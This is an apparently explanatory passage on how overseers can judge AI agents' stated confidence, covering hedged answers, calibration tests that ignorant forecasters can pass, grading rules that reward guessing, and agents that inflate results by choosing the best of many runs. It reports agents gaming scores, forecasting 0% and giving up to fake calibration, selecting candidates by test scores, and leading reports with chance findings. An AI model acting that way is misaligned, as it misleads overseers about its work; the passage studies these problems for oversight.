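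Hedged answers may have scored lower mainly because they left out correct details that the models could have given. One question was about how the light emitted by doubly ionised lithium compares with hydrogen's. The model's plain answer correctly gave the wavelengths as one ninth as long, but its hedged answer said only that they are typically shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. The instructions had told the models that they did not need to be accurate, which did little to encourage precise answers.

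An agent that hedged only when it didn't know the answer would lose less. Khatore and colleagues also used the same fixed instructions for every question, and they call for testing tactics that adapt to the grader. Reinforcement learning could find such tactics by itself if they scored well.

Whether a list of possible answers earns credit depends largely on the grader's instructions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to accept a response that "matches, implies or covers the correct answer" and to ignore cues in the wording. A grader that took this literally would accept "Canberra or Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

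An older design, SimpleQA, avoids the problem. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one indisputable answer. The grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, whether or not the model adds that it is unsure. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, even if the model expresses doubt about van Dijk. A response that names nobody counts as not attempted.

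The design therefore allows an answer to express doubt but penalises a second, incompatible answer. Vague wording also gets no credit. If the right number is 120,000, "more than 50,000" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts that number. *Cortex* (2026) still uses the three grades, and its instructions treat a response that is "too vague to make a factual claim" like a refusal.

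Even when each response is graded well, the way the grades are combined can reward guessing. Wei and colleagues combined two percentages into an F-score: the share of all questions the model got right, and the share it got right among those it attempted. They point out that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score, but a less likely guess can raise it too, because the threshold is again half the model's current score. GPT-4o scored 38%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. It left only 1% of the questions unattempted.

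As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The evaluator has to choose the penalty, which should reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### What a hedge in words reveals

People often say "I think" or "it might be" when they are unsure, so an overseer might hope to spot an agent's guesses from their wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models hedge in this way without being asked. They put 142 factual questions to five models whose weights anyone can download, asking each question both in full and with a vital detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

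The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% compared with 40%), but an overseer who checked only the hedged answers would have missed 75.3% of the errors.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. With the percentages above, only the wrong answer is hedged in 22% of such pairs and only the right one in 8%. The two tie in the remaining 70%, and adding half of those ties to the 22% gives 0.57. Sadi and colleagues sorted the wording into three levels instead of two and got 0.56, barely better than chance.

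The incomplete questions were a harder test of honesty, because a model that answered one had to guess what it was about. The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, a third of the time. Of the answers they gave, 52% were wrong, up from 39% for the complete versions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers, compared with 22% for the complete versions, and the difference could have been chance. The models stated what they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers.

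The wording of the instructions may account for some of this, because the models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which could discourage hedging. The three models that could reason at length used their lowest setting. The coding was also strict, so an answer containing "likely" or "generally" did not count as hedged. The study included no proprietary models and no agents on long tasks, so it can't show how often those hedge.

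However, it uncovered a problem in grading. The two graders agreed closely, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team had to relabel 247 responses as abstentions. An agent graded by the original rule would have learned that asking which chief the user meant was no better than inventing one.

Asking the model for numerical probabilities might reveal more than waiting for it to hedge on its own. The probabilities can also be wrong, but an overseer can check them against results.

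### Plans with a branch for every result

Like a hedged answer, a contingent plan allows for several outcomes, but its purpose is to guide action, so covering every case can be a strength. The plan is sound if each branch commits to a different action and someone can observe the event that triggers it in time to act. The triggers must also be written down before anyone knows the result.

Suppose the agent proposes this plan for the shop: if the payment service is at fault, repair it; if the database is at fault, repair that; and likewise for the network and the clock. The plan covers every case, so it will match whatever the owner eventually finds. But each repair depends on a diagnosis, and the owner has no way to observe which diagnosis is true, so the original problem of finding the fault remains.

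A sound plan starts with something the owner can see. The agent could propose sending fifty test orders through a dummy payment service. If they all arrive, the owner should restore the previous version of the real payment service. If some vanish, the owner should write fifty records directly to the database. If some of those vanish too, the owner should restore the database's old settings. If they are all saved, the owner should test the network and, if it works, reset the clock.

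A trigger's reliability depends on details such as the number of test orders. If the shop loses one order in ten, there is a 0.5% chance that all fifty test orders will arrive while the fault is still present. With ten test orders the chance would be 35%, and the owner might often follow the wrong branch.

The order of the tests is also evidence of how well the agent understands the problem. If each test reliably confirms or rules out one cause, checking the causes from most to least likely takes 1.7 tests on average, while the reverse order takes 2.8, even though both plans cover every cause. When the plan succeeds, the agent deserves credit for choosing informative tests, but not for knowing the cause in advance, which it never claimed to do.

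Forecasts are easier to fake this way. Suppose the owner cuts prices and asks what will happen to next month's sales. The agent replies that sales should rise if customers respond well, but could fall if competitors cut their prices too. Half of this reply will look right whether sales rise or fall. But it doesn't help the owner decide how much stock to order, and the owner can only tell whether customers responded well from the sales figures the agent was asked to predict.

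A better forecast would name the main competitor and a date. If that competitor has matched the new prices by the tenth of the month, the agent expects sales to stay within 2% of their present level, and the owner should keep the usual order. If it has not, the agent expects sales to rise by 5% to 10%, and the owner should order more. The owner can check the competitor's prices on the tenth, while there is still time to change the order. This forecast would also be wrong if the competitor kept its prices unchanged and sales fell.

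Even in this forecast, the agent has not said how likely the competitor is to match the cut, so it can't be wrong about that. The month's sales will also test only one of the two branches. If the competitor matches the cut, the owner will never find out whether sales would otherwise have risen by 5%, and a correct prediction on one branch is no reason to trust the other.

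## What calibration can and cannot show

An overseer can check a numerical probability, but only against a series of results. If an agent gives itself a 70% chance of fixing a bug and then fails, the forecast may still have been sound, because a 70% chance of success leaves a 30% chance of failure. If the agent forecasts 70% for each of a hundred bugs and fixes only forty, it was overconfident.

### Four agents with the same success rate

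An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that tasks it gives a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time. Suppose two agents each succeed at 30% of a company's tasks. The first forecasts 30% for every task. The second forecasts 90% for a quarter of the tasks and succeeds at 90% of them, then forecasts 10% for the rest and succeeds at 10% of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first could make its forecasts without reading the tasks, while the company can use the second agent's forecasts to decide which tasks to give it.

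Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out right than to cases that turn out wrong. Sadi and colleagues applied AUROC to hedged wording. Here it measures discrimination by comparing the forecasts for successes with those for failures. The constant agent has an AUROC of 0.5, and the sorting agent has an AUROC of 0.86.

Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rate, the overall share of successes. Measured as the average squared distance, it is zero for the constant agent and 0.12 for the sorting agent. Sharpness alone is weak evidence of competence, because a bluffing agent can pick a quarter of the tasks at random, forecast 90% on those and 10% on the others, and be as sharp as the sorting agent.

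The Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecasts as a whole. It is the average squared difference between each forecast f and its result y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

A lower score is better. The constant agent scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The sorting agent scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on the tasks with a 90% forecast, and also 0.09 on the others. The score also rewards honesty, because an agent that believes its chance is p but reports f expects a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p.

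Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use an old result that splits the score in two. Put all the cases with the same forecast f into one bin, and let r be the share of successes in that bin. Then:

Brier score = average of (f − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The first part is the calibration score, which is zero if every forecast matches the success rate in its bin. The second is the refinement score, which is low if each bin contains mostly successes or mostly failures. The table adds the bluffing agent and an overconfident agent, which divides the tasks the same way the sorting agent does but forecasts 100% and 50% instead of 90% and 10%.

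| Agent | Sharpness | AUROC | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Bluffing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The overconfident agent distinguishes between tasks as well as the sorting agent does, yet its Brier score is no better than the constant agent's. An overseer with a record of past forecasts can correct this by treating every "50%" as 10% and every "100%" as 90%. Foster and Hart prove that a similar correction works while the forecasts are still coming in. It replaces each forecast with the share of earlier forecasts of the same value that came true, and in the long run it lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score. No such correction helps the constant agent, because all its tasks are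 in one bin. Correcting calibration therefore can't make up for an agent's failure to distinguish between tasks.

### Passing a test without knowledge

The constant agent must at least know the base rate, but economists and statisticians have shown that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing it.

A very weak test compares only the average forecast with the overall success rate. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe an easy way to pass it. The forecaster starts at 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of successes, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a success, so after a hundred tasks the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the success rate, whatever the results were. These forecasts are useless for any decision.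 If 30% of tasks succeed at random, their Brier score is about 0.42, twice the constant agent's.

A full calibration test would catch this trick, because only 30% of the "100%" forecasts would come true. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass the full test too if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, meaning whatever determines the results. A forecaster that doesn't randomize loses, because Nature can work out each forecast in advance and produce a success exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Randomizing prevents this because Nature can't know the next forecast, even if it knows the forecaster's method.

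Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the field, give a short version of the proof:

1. The forecaster may use only a fixed set of probabilities, such as whole percentages, and its loss is its calibration score.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any odds it uses to pick results at random. The forecaster could then calculate the true probability of each result and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough rounds, its calibration score would almost certainly be tiny.
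3. The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player can do well after learning the opponent's randomised strategy, that player also has a randomised strategy that does equally well without learning it.
4. So the forecaster has a single randomised method that keeps its expected calibration score tiny against every possible sequence of results.

Better tests do not solve the problem by themselves. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a forecaster can pass any test that does not reject the truth, on any sequence of results. A test does not reject the truth if someone who states the real probabilities will almost certainly pass it. The argument is similar to the previous one. A forecaster who knew the real probabilities could announce them and pass, so by a more general minimax theorem, some randomised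 method passes whatever the results.

Sandroni's theorem covers tests that end after a fixed number of results. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests that can go on for as long as the tester likes, under three assumptions:

- The test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, whatever they are.
- It judges a forecaster only on the results so far and the forecasts made for them.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several tests.

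Shmaya later removed nearly all remaining limits on the form of such a test. Olszewski and Sandroni also consider a contract that pays for forecasts and punishes the forecaster if a test of this kind rejects them. They conclude that if an informed expert would accept the contract, so would an ignorant one who considers only the worst case, however severe the punishment.

### Ways to catch an ignorant forecaster

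Every way around these theorems drops one of their assumptions. One way is to require more from the forecaster than forecasts for events that took place. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that accepts the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Tests of this kind require a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after results that never occur. Few human experts could write down such a theory, but an overseer can approximate one for an AI agent by resetting it and asking what it would forecast after different results. These tests can also take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster.

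Another way to test forecasters is to compare them. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. The impossibility proofs relied on the fact that a lottery over possible odds is itself a set of odds, which an ignorant forecaster could announce. That no longer works when a rival knows which odds the lottery produced.

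Foster and Vohra note in their survey that the test amounts to comparing likelihoods. For each expert, the tester multiplies the probabilities the expert gave to what actually happened. For the company's agents, the record of twenty tasks would typically be about 300 times as likely under the sorting agent's forecasts as under the constant agent's. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, take a related approach, checking whether each expert stays calibrated when the tester looks separately at cases where the other experts made different predictions. For example, on the tasks where the sorting agent forecast 90%, the constant agent's 30% would be badly wrong.

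Comparing experts works only if at least one of them is informed. The survey cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if none of the experts knows the truth, each can produce false forecasts that pass the test, even without coordinating.

A tester can also exploit limits on computing power. The theorems show that a method for passing exists, but not that anyone could run it. According to the survey, Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a hard problem. The results to be forecast are a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails any forecaster that did not give the correct factors a high probability. Checking the factors is easy, but there is no publicly known fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Vohra and Foster therefore advise scepticism when a forecaster passes a simple test and is vastly more complicated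 than the test, and a large language model judged by a calibration chart fits that description.

The theorems apply only partly to agents. They assume a tester who knows nothing about where the results come from, so that any pattern is possible. An overseer of agents usually chooses the tasks and can put them in random order. If the order is random, an agent that knows nothing about the individual tasks can beat the constant agent's Brier score only by luck. An agent that reliably scores well below 0.21 on the company's tasks must know something about them.

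An agent whose forecasts are informative may still know only something trivial. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that a predictor that saw only how many steps an agent had taken and how much it had written reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86 in three simulated environments. In two of them, it matched or beat the agent's own confidence, even after the agent was trained to improve that confidence. An agent that has taken many steps is probably stuck, and an overseer can count steps without the agent's help. An overseer should therefore compare an agent's forecasts with the best simple rule available as well as with the base rate.

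### Grades that reward guessing

A model may also be able to estimate its own uncertainty but have no incentive to express it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual way of grading models discourages them from expressing uncertainty. A right-or-wrong grade gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. They reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade this way. Developers use the scores to choose among models and training methods, so the pressure to guess affects what they build.

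Their example uses SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions whose grading rules came up in the discussion of hedged answers. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so it would rank first on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy.

Grading is only half of the explanation in "Why Language Models Hallucinate". The paper also proves that the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, produces errors even if the text contains none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a well-calibrated predictor spreads probability over many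 plausible dates and sometimes produces a false one. Calibration here refers to the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, which can differ from the confidence it states to a user. Later training is supposed to remove the errors from the first stage, but grading answers only as right or wrong works against this.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p) from answering. Answering is better than abstaining only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Wei and colleagues had already suggested penalties for SimpleQA. The new element is telling the model the penalty, so that it can adjust how readily it guesses.

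Four leading models of late 2025 answered every SimpleQA question either directly or by a more careful method, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the careful method lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about the headline figure would have dropped the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the careful method scored higher for every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the instructions were always to answer, so a model using the careful method chose the better of its two answers.

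Stating the penalty also exposed overconfidence. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did, so the model adjusted its behaviour somewhat. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero when they answered directly, which is worse than if they had never answered.

An overseer can measure a model's confidence without asking for a percentage by varying the stated penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answers when the penalty is one point but abstains when it is three acts as if its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. Kalai and colleagues concede that users seldom state a penalty, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary requests.

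### What agents know about their own chances

Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of how reliable agents became over 24 months of model development, reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. An agent whose confidence is far too high on average can become better calibrated by lowering every forecast, but this doesn't help show which tasks it will fail.

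Consistency also remained low in Princeton's evaluations. Agents completed many more tasks at least once in several runs than they completed in every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Low consistency limits how accurate any forecast can be. One of Dragoi and colleagues' two hypothetical models succeeds half the time on every task, so the best forecast is always 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The other always solves the same half of the tasks, so perfect forecasts are possible. Some of the weak discrimination in agents may therefore come from erratic performance, which an agent couldn't predict even if it knew its own abilities perfectly.

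Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to forecast their success on 100 demanding software problems. For each problem, one agent wrote a patch and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, the second agent saw only the problem and the existing code, and could not run the code. In another, it reviewed the finished patch. The last row of the table gives the Brier score each model would get if it always forecast its own overall success rate.

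| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reviewing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after reviewing the patch | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
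| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every model was overconfident both before the work and after seeing the patch, and a constant forecast would have scored better than any of them. Seeing the patch did not help the models tell success from failure. All three did this slightly better before the work, although with 100 problems the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. In one case, the agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, an exact setting that it could not look up. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

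Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. A simple statistical correction of the original forecasts gave much better calibration. For the other two models, confidence fell further on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

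The models also tended to share their mistakes. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Comparing forecasters fails in this case because none of them is well informed. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Princeton's findings suggest that newer models are better calibrated.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts directly. Hathidara had a small model state its chance of success at every step of simulated household tasks, and rewarded it both for succeeding and for forecasting accurately, as measured by the Brier score. Before training, its average confidence was 48%, although only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs. Training cut the average gap between confidence and success rate from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement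 came from learning the base rate, and that a constant forecast could match that part.

Among the early steps on which the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to about 60%, compared with a success rate of about 20% across all runs. To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara separated discrimination between different tasks from discrimination between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent had become better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling which of its attempts at a task would succeed. In a second environment, made up of text games, it did improve at judging attempts during the first few steps.

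An agent can have a high AUROC over a mixed set of tasks and still be unable to choose the one correct patch among fifty. That choice requires discriminating between attempts at the same task, whereas an agent deciding which tasks to accept needs to compare different tasks.

Agents that search the web seem to judge their work better once it is finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at each step while answering difficult research questions. Halfway through a run, none of the signals they examined, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the last step, stated confidence reached 0.85. The early signal is probably weak because agents often change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change, with an average of 8.5 per run, so early confidence often concerned an approach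 that the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again.

The contrast with Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers may come from the difference in tasks. A research agent can often check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, whereas a reviewer who cannot run a patch has to imagine how it might fail. Data analysis seems closer to the reviewer's harder task. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read finished analyses and estimated how often a rerun, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the rerun results at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, but at only 0.18 when there was none, which is when an overseer most needs a warning.

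### Confidence before and after the result

Suppose a company wants to know which of forty settings trains the best model, and thinks its agent is equally likely to know or to be guessing. Before training begins, an agent that knows would always name the winner, while one that guesses would name it one time in forty. If the agent names the winner at that point, the odds that it knows rise from even to 40 to 1. If it names the winner after seeing the scores, the odds stay even, because either kind of agent could have read them.

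The same holds for stated confidence. An agent that already knows its results can claim to have given every success a 100% chance and every failure a 0% chance of succeeding, which gives a Brier score of zero. A smaller adjustment is enough to fake calibration. Foster and Hart note that anyone can make a set of forecasts perfectly calibrated in retrospect, for example by changing every 70% to 40% if only 40% of those events occurred. A forecast is evidence of knowledge only if it was made when it could still have turned out badly, before the result was known.

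An agent's stated confidence is a forecast only if the agent gives it before learning the result, which may be long before the overseer learns it. The final confidence that Li and colleagues measured was still a forecast, because the agents had finished their work but had not seen the correct answers. An agent that runs a complete set of tests and then reports 99% confidence has seen most of the result. Its report helps the overseer decide whether to install this patch, but it is weak evidence of the agent's foresight on a task without tests.

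A forecast also has to specify an event. An agent with a 5% chance of success per independent attempt can correctly forecast a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts and a 5% chance of succeeding on the next one. A customer who will give the agent only one try needs the 5% forecast. The overseer also needs a record of every forecast the agent made, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Otherwise the agent could make many forecasts and later quote only the good ones.

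An agent that forecasts its own work has another advantage over a weather forecaster, because it can influence the result. Control over an event can also ruin someone else's calibration. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes a person who sees each forecast and then makes the event happen only if the forecast was below 50%.

 

An agent can use the same kind of control to make its own record look better. If its reward depends only on the Brier score, it can forecast 0%, give up at once and score perfectly. Adding one point for success removes this incentive. An agent that has a chance p of succeeding, forecasts p and tries the task earns p on average for success and loses p(1 − p) on the forecast, a net gain of p², while giving up earns nothing. Hathidara's training combined the two rewards roughly this way, and the agent's success rate on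 the household tasks stayed about the same while its forecasts improved.

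## Why the best of many noisy results looks better than it is

An agent that sees its results before choosing which one to report can mislead an overseer without stating any confidence. Every measurement contains some luck, and the highest of many usually contains more good luck than the others, so it looks better than it is. This exaggeration grows with the number of attempts and the noise in each.

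### The best of forty scores

This calculation assumes N equally good attempts whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores, and about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the true mean. If a single score has probability F(x) of falling below x, the best of N independent scores falls below x with probability F(x)^N, because all N must fall below it. A computer can calculate the average best score from this. The last column of the table applies the result to the earlier example of forty training runs, with a true mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2.

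| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true mean | Expected best score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 63.7 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 64.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 65.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.5 |

The agent in the example reported a score of 64, which is about what the best of forty runs should score even if the change is worthless. Each run then has only a 2% chance of scoring 64 or more, so the chance that at least one of the forty does is 60%.

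The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of attempts and in direct proportion to the noise. The agent could have used the same forty runs to test ten variants four times each. The average of four runs has half the standard deviation of a single run, so the best of the ten averages would be about 61.5.

Choosing the highest score makes sense when some attempts really are better than others. Suppose the agent tries forty different methods whose true quality varies around 60 with a standard deviation of 1, while luck still adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best observed score will be about 64.8. Only a fifth of the variance comes from real differences, so on average only a fifth of the winner's lead over 60 is real, and its true quality is about 61. The agent has found a slightly better method, but the gain it reports is about five times the real one.

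### Twenty tests and a false alarm

Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, that there is no real effect, is true. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one test in twenty is significant by chance.

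With k independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 64% for 20 tests and 95% for 59. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with false alarms in place of successes.

The score of 64 would have a p-value of about 0.023 if the agent had made only one run. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and cautious remedy, multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. For forty runs it gives 0.91, which is no evidence of an improvement. But an overseer who doesn't know about the other thirty-nine runs can't apply it.

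In data analysis, even the agent may not know how many tests to count. Three ways of measuring an outcome, four age groups and two ways of handling missing answers allow 24 analyses of the same data. Each may be reasonable, and an analyst who looks at the data before choosing one has already made use of chance patterns in it. Because the analyses overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm would be lower than the 71% for 24 independent tests, but it could still be far above the 5% for a single test.

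### Choosing by the test score

A standard defence against this in machine learning is to split the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first, choose among versions using the second (the validation data), and measure the chosen version once on the third (the test data). Since the test data played no part in the choice, the selection doesn't inflate the test score. The defence is weaker against a lucky training run, which can produce a better model even when the method is no better.

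*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines whether two systems that automate research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, maintain this separation. Both plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Each also has a component that rates finished experiments and selects which to develop or report.

The systems might have memorised results on well-known problems, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. A model sees a sequence of coloured shapes and must accept or reject it according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from the logs of each of 20 research projects on this task. Each project's five candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data.

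In the control condition, the rating component received the five candidates unaltered. In the manipulated condition, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score and vice versa. They repeated each choice ten times per project, which gave 200 trials per condition for each system. A component that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates in both conditions.

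| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, manipulated | The AI Scientist v2, control | The AI Scientist v2, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, but The AI Scientist v2 relied on them much more. It chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in almost half of the manipulated trials, but never in the control condition. Agent Laboratory still chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores more often than any other. Agent Laboratory rates each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once, which may contribute to the difference.

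The manipulation made validation and test scores conflict more sharply than real candidates' scores usually do. A careful researcher who saw excellent validation scores next to terrible test scores would suspect an error and might reasonably refuse to report that candidate, but should then look for the error rather than pick the candidate with the highest test score. The experiment therefore shows that both systems let test scores influence their choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper.

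The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy tests. When its instructions listed the best previous score on each of 20 problem sets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when the instructions omitted those scores. Both systems are from 2025 and ran on models that are now old. An automated auditor that read only the finished papers did little better than chance at detecting selection by test score.

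### Significant findings in data without effects

More recent agents also select heavily when they analyse data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

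The agent's task was to report "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, explain its choice and discuss the alternatives. The instructions encouraged it to explore the data, and it could choose the outcome, the date, the group of participants and which background characteristics to adjust for. The table shows how often four agents led their reports with a significant result, and how they handled the number of tests in those reports.

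| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Median number of tests the agent counted | Corrected for the number of tests | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The four agents presented a false alarm as their main finding between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test fixed in advance. With 90 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99%, so an agent that searches this widely for a significant result will nearly always find one.

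The individual analyses were sound. In a related experiment with the same instructions, Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs that GPT-6-Luna had written and ran them on thousands of new data sets without effects. The programs gave false alarms only 4% to 6% of the time. The problem came from choosing an analysis and testing it on the same data, so an overseer who checked the agent's code line by line would have found nothing wrong.

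Real data gave similar results. Gunsilius and colleagues used data from three published studies, on a workplace health programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. In the first two, they shuffled the labels showing which participants had received the treatment, and in the third they invented a treatment that nobody had received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such data sets.

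### Replaying the agent

Nobody can rewind a human researcher and see which analysis they would have chosen if the data had come out differently. An agent can start again from the same instructions with no memory of its first run, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly its choice depended on the results:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value. It saves the code for its chosen analysis, and states the statistical model and null hypothesis behind it.
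2. The overseer draws random subsamples of the data, each containing, for example, a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved code on each.
3. The overseer sorts the subsamples into two groups. The favourable group contains those where the saved analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one.
4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses each subsample from scratch, following the original instructions. It commits to its own analysis, and only then compares it with the original.
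5. The overseer counts how often the copies chose the original analysis in each group.

If the copies choose the original analysis equally often in both groups, the choice did not depend on how favourable its result was, and the p-value needs no correction. If they choose it mainly in the favourable group, the p-value is too low.

Bayes' rule turns these counts into a correction. Let u be the reported p-value. The overseer wants to know how often this analysis would give a p-value of u or less when there is no effect, counting only the cases in which the agent chooses it:

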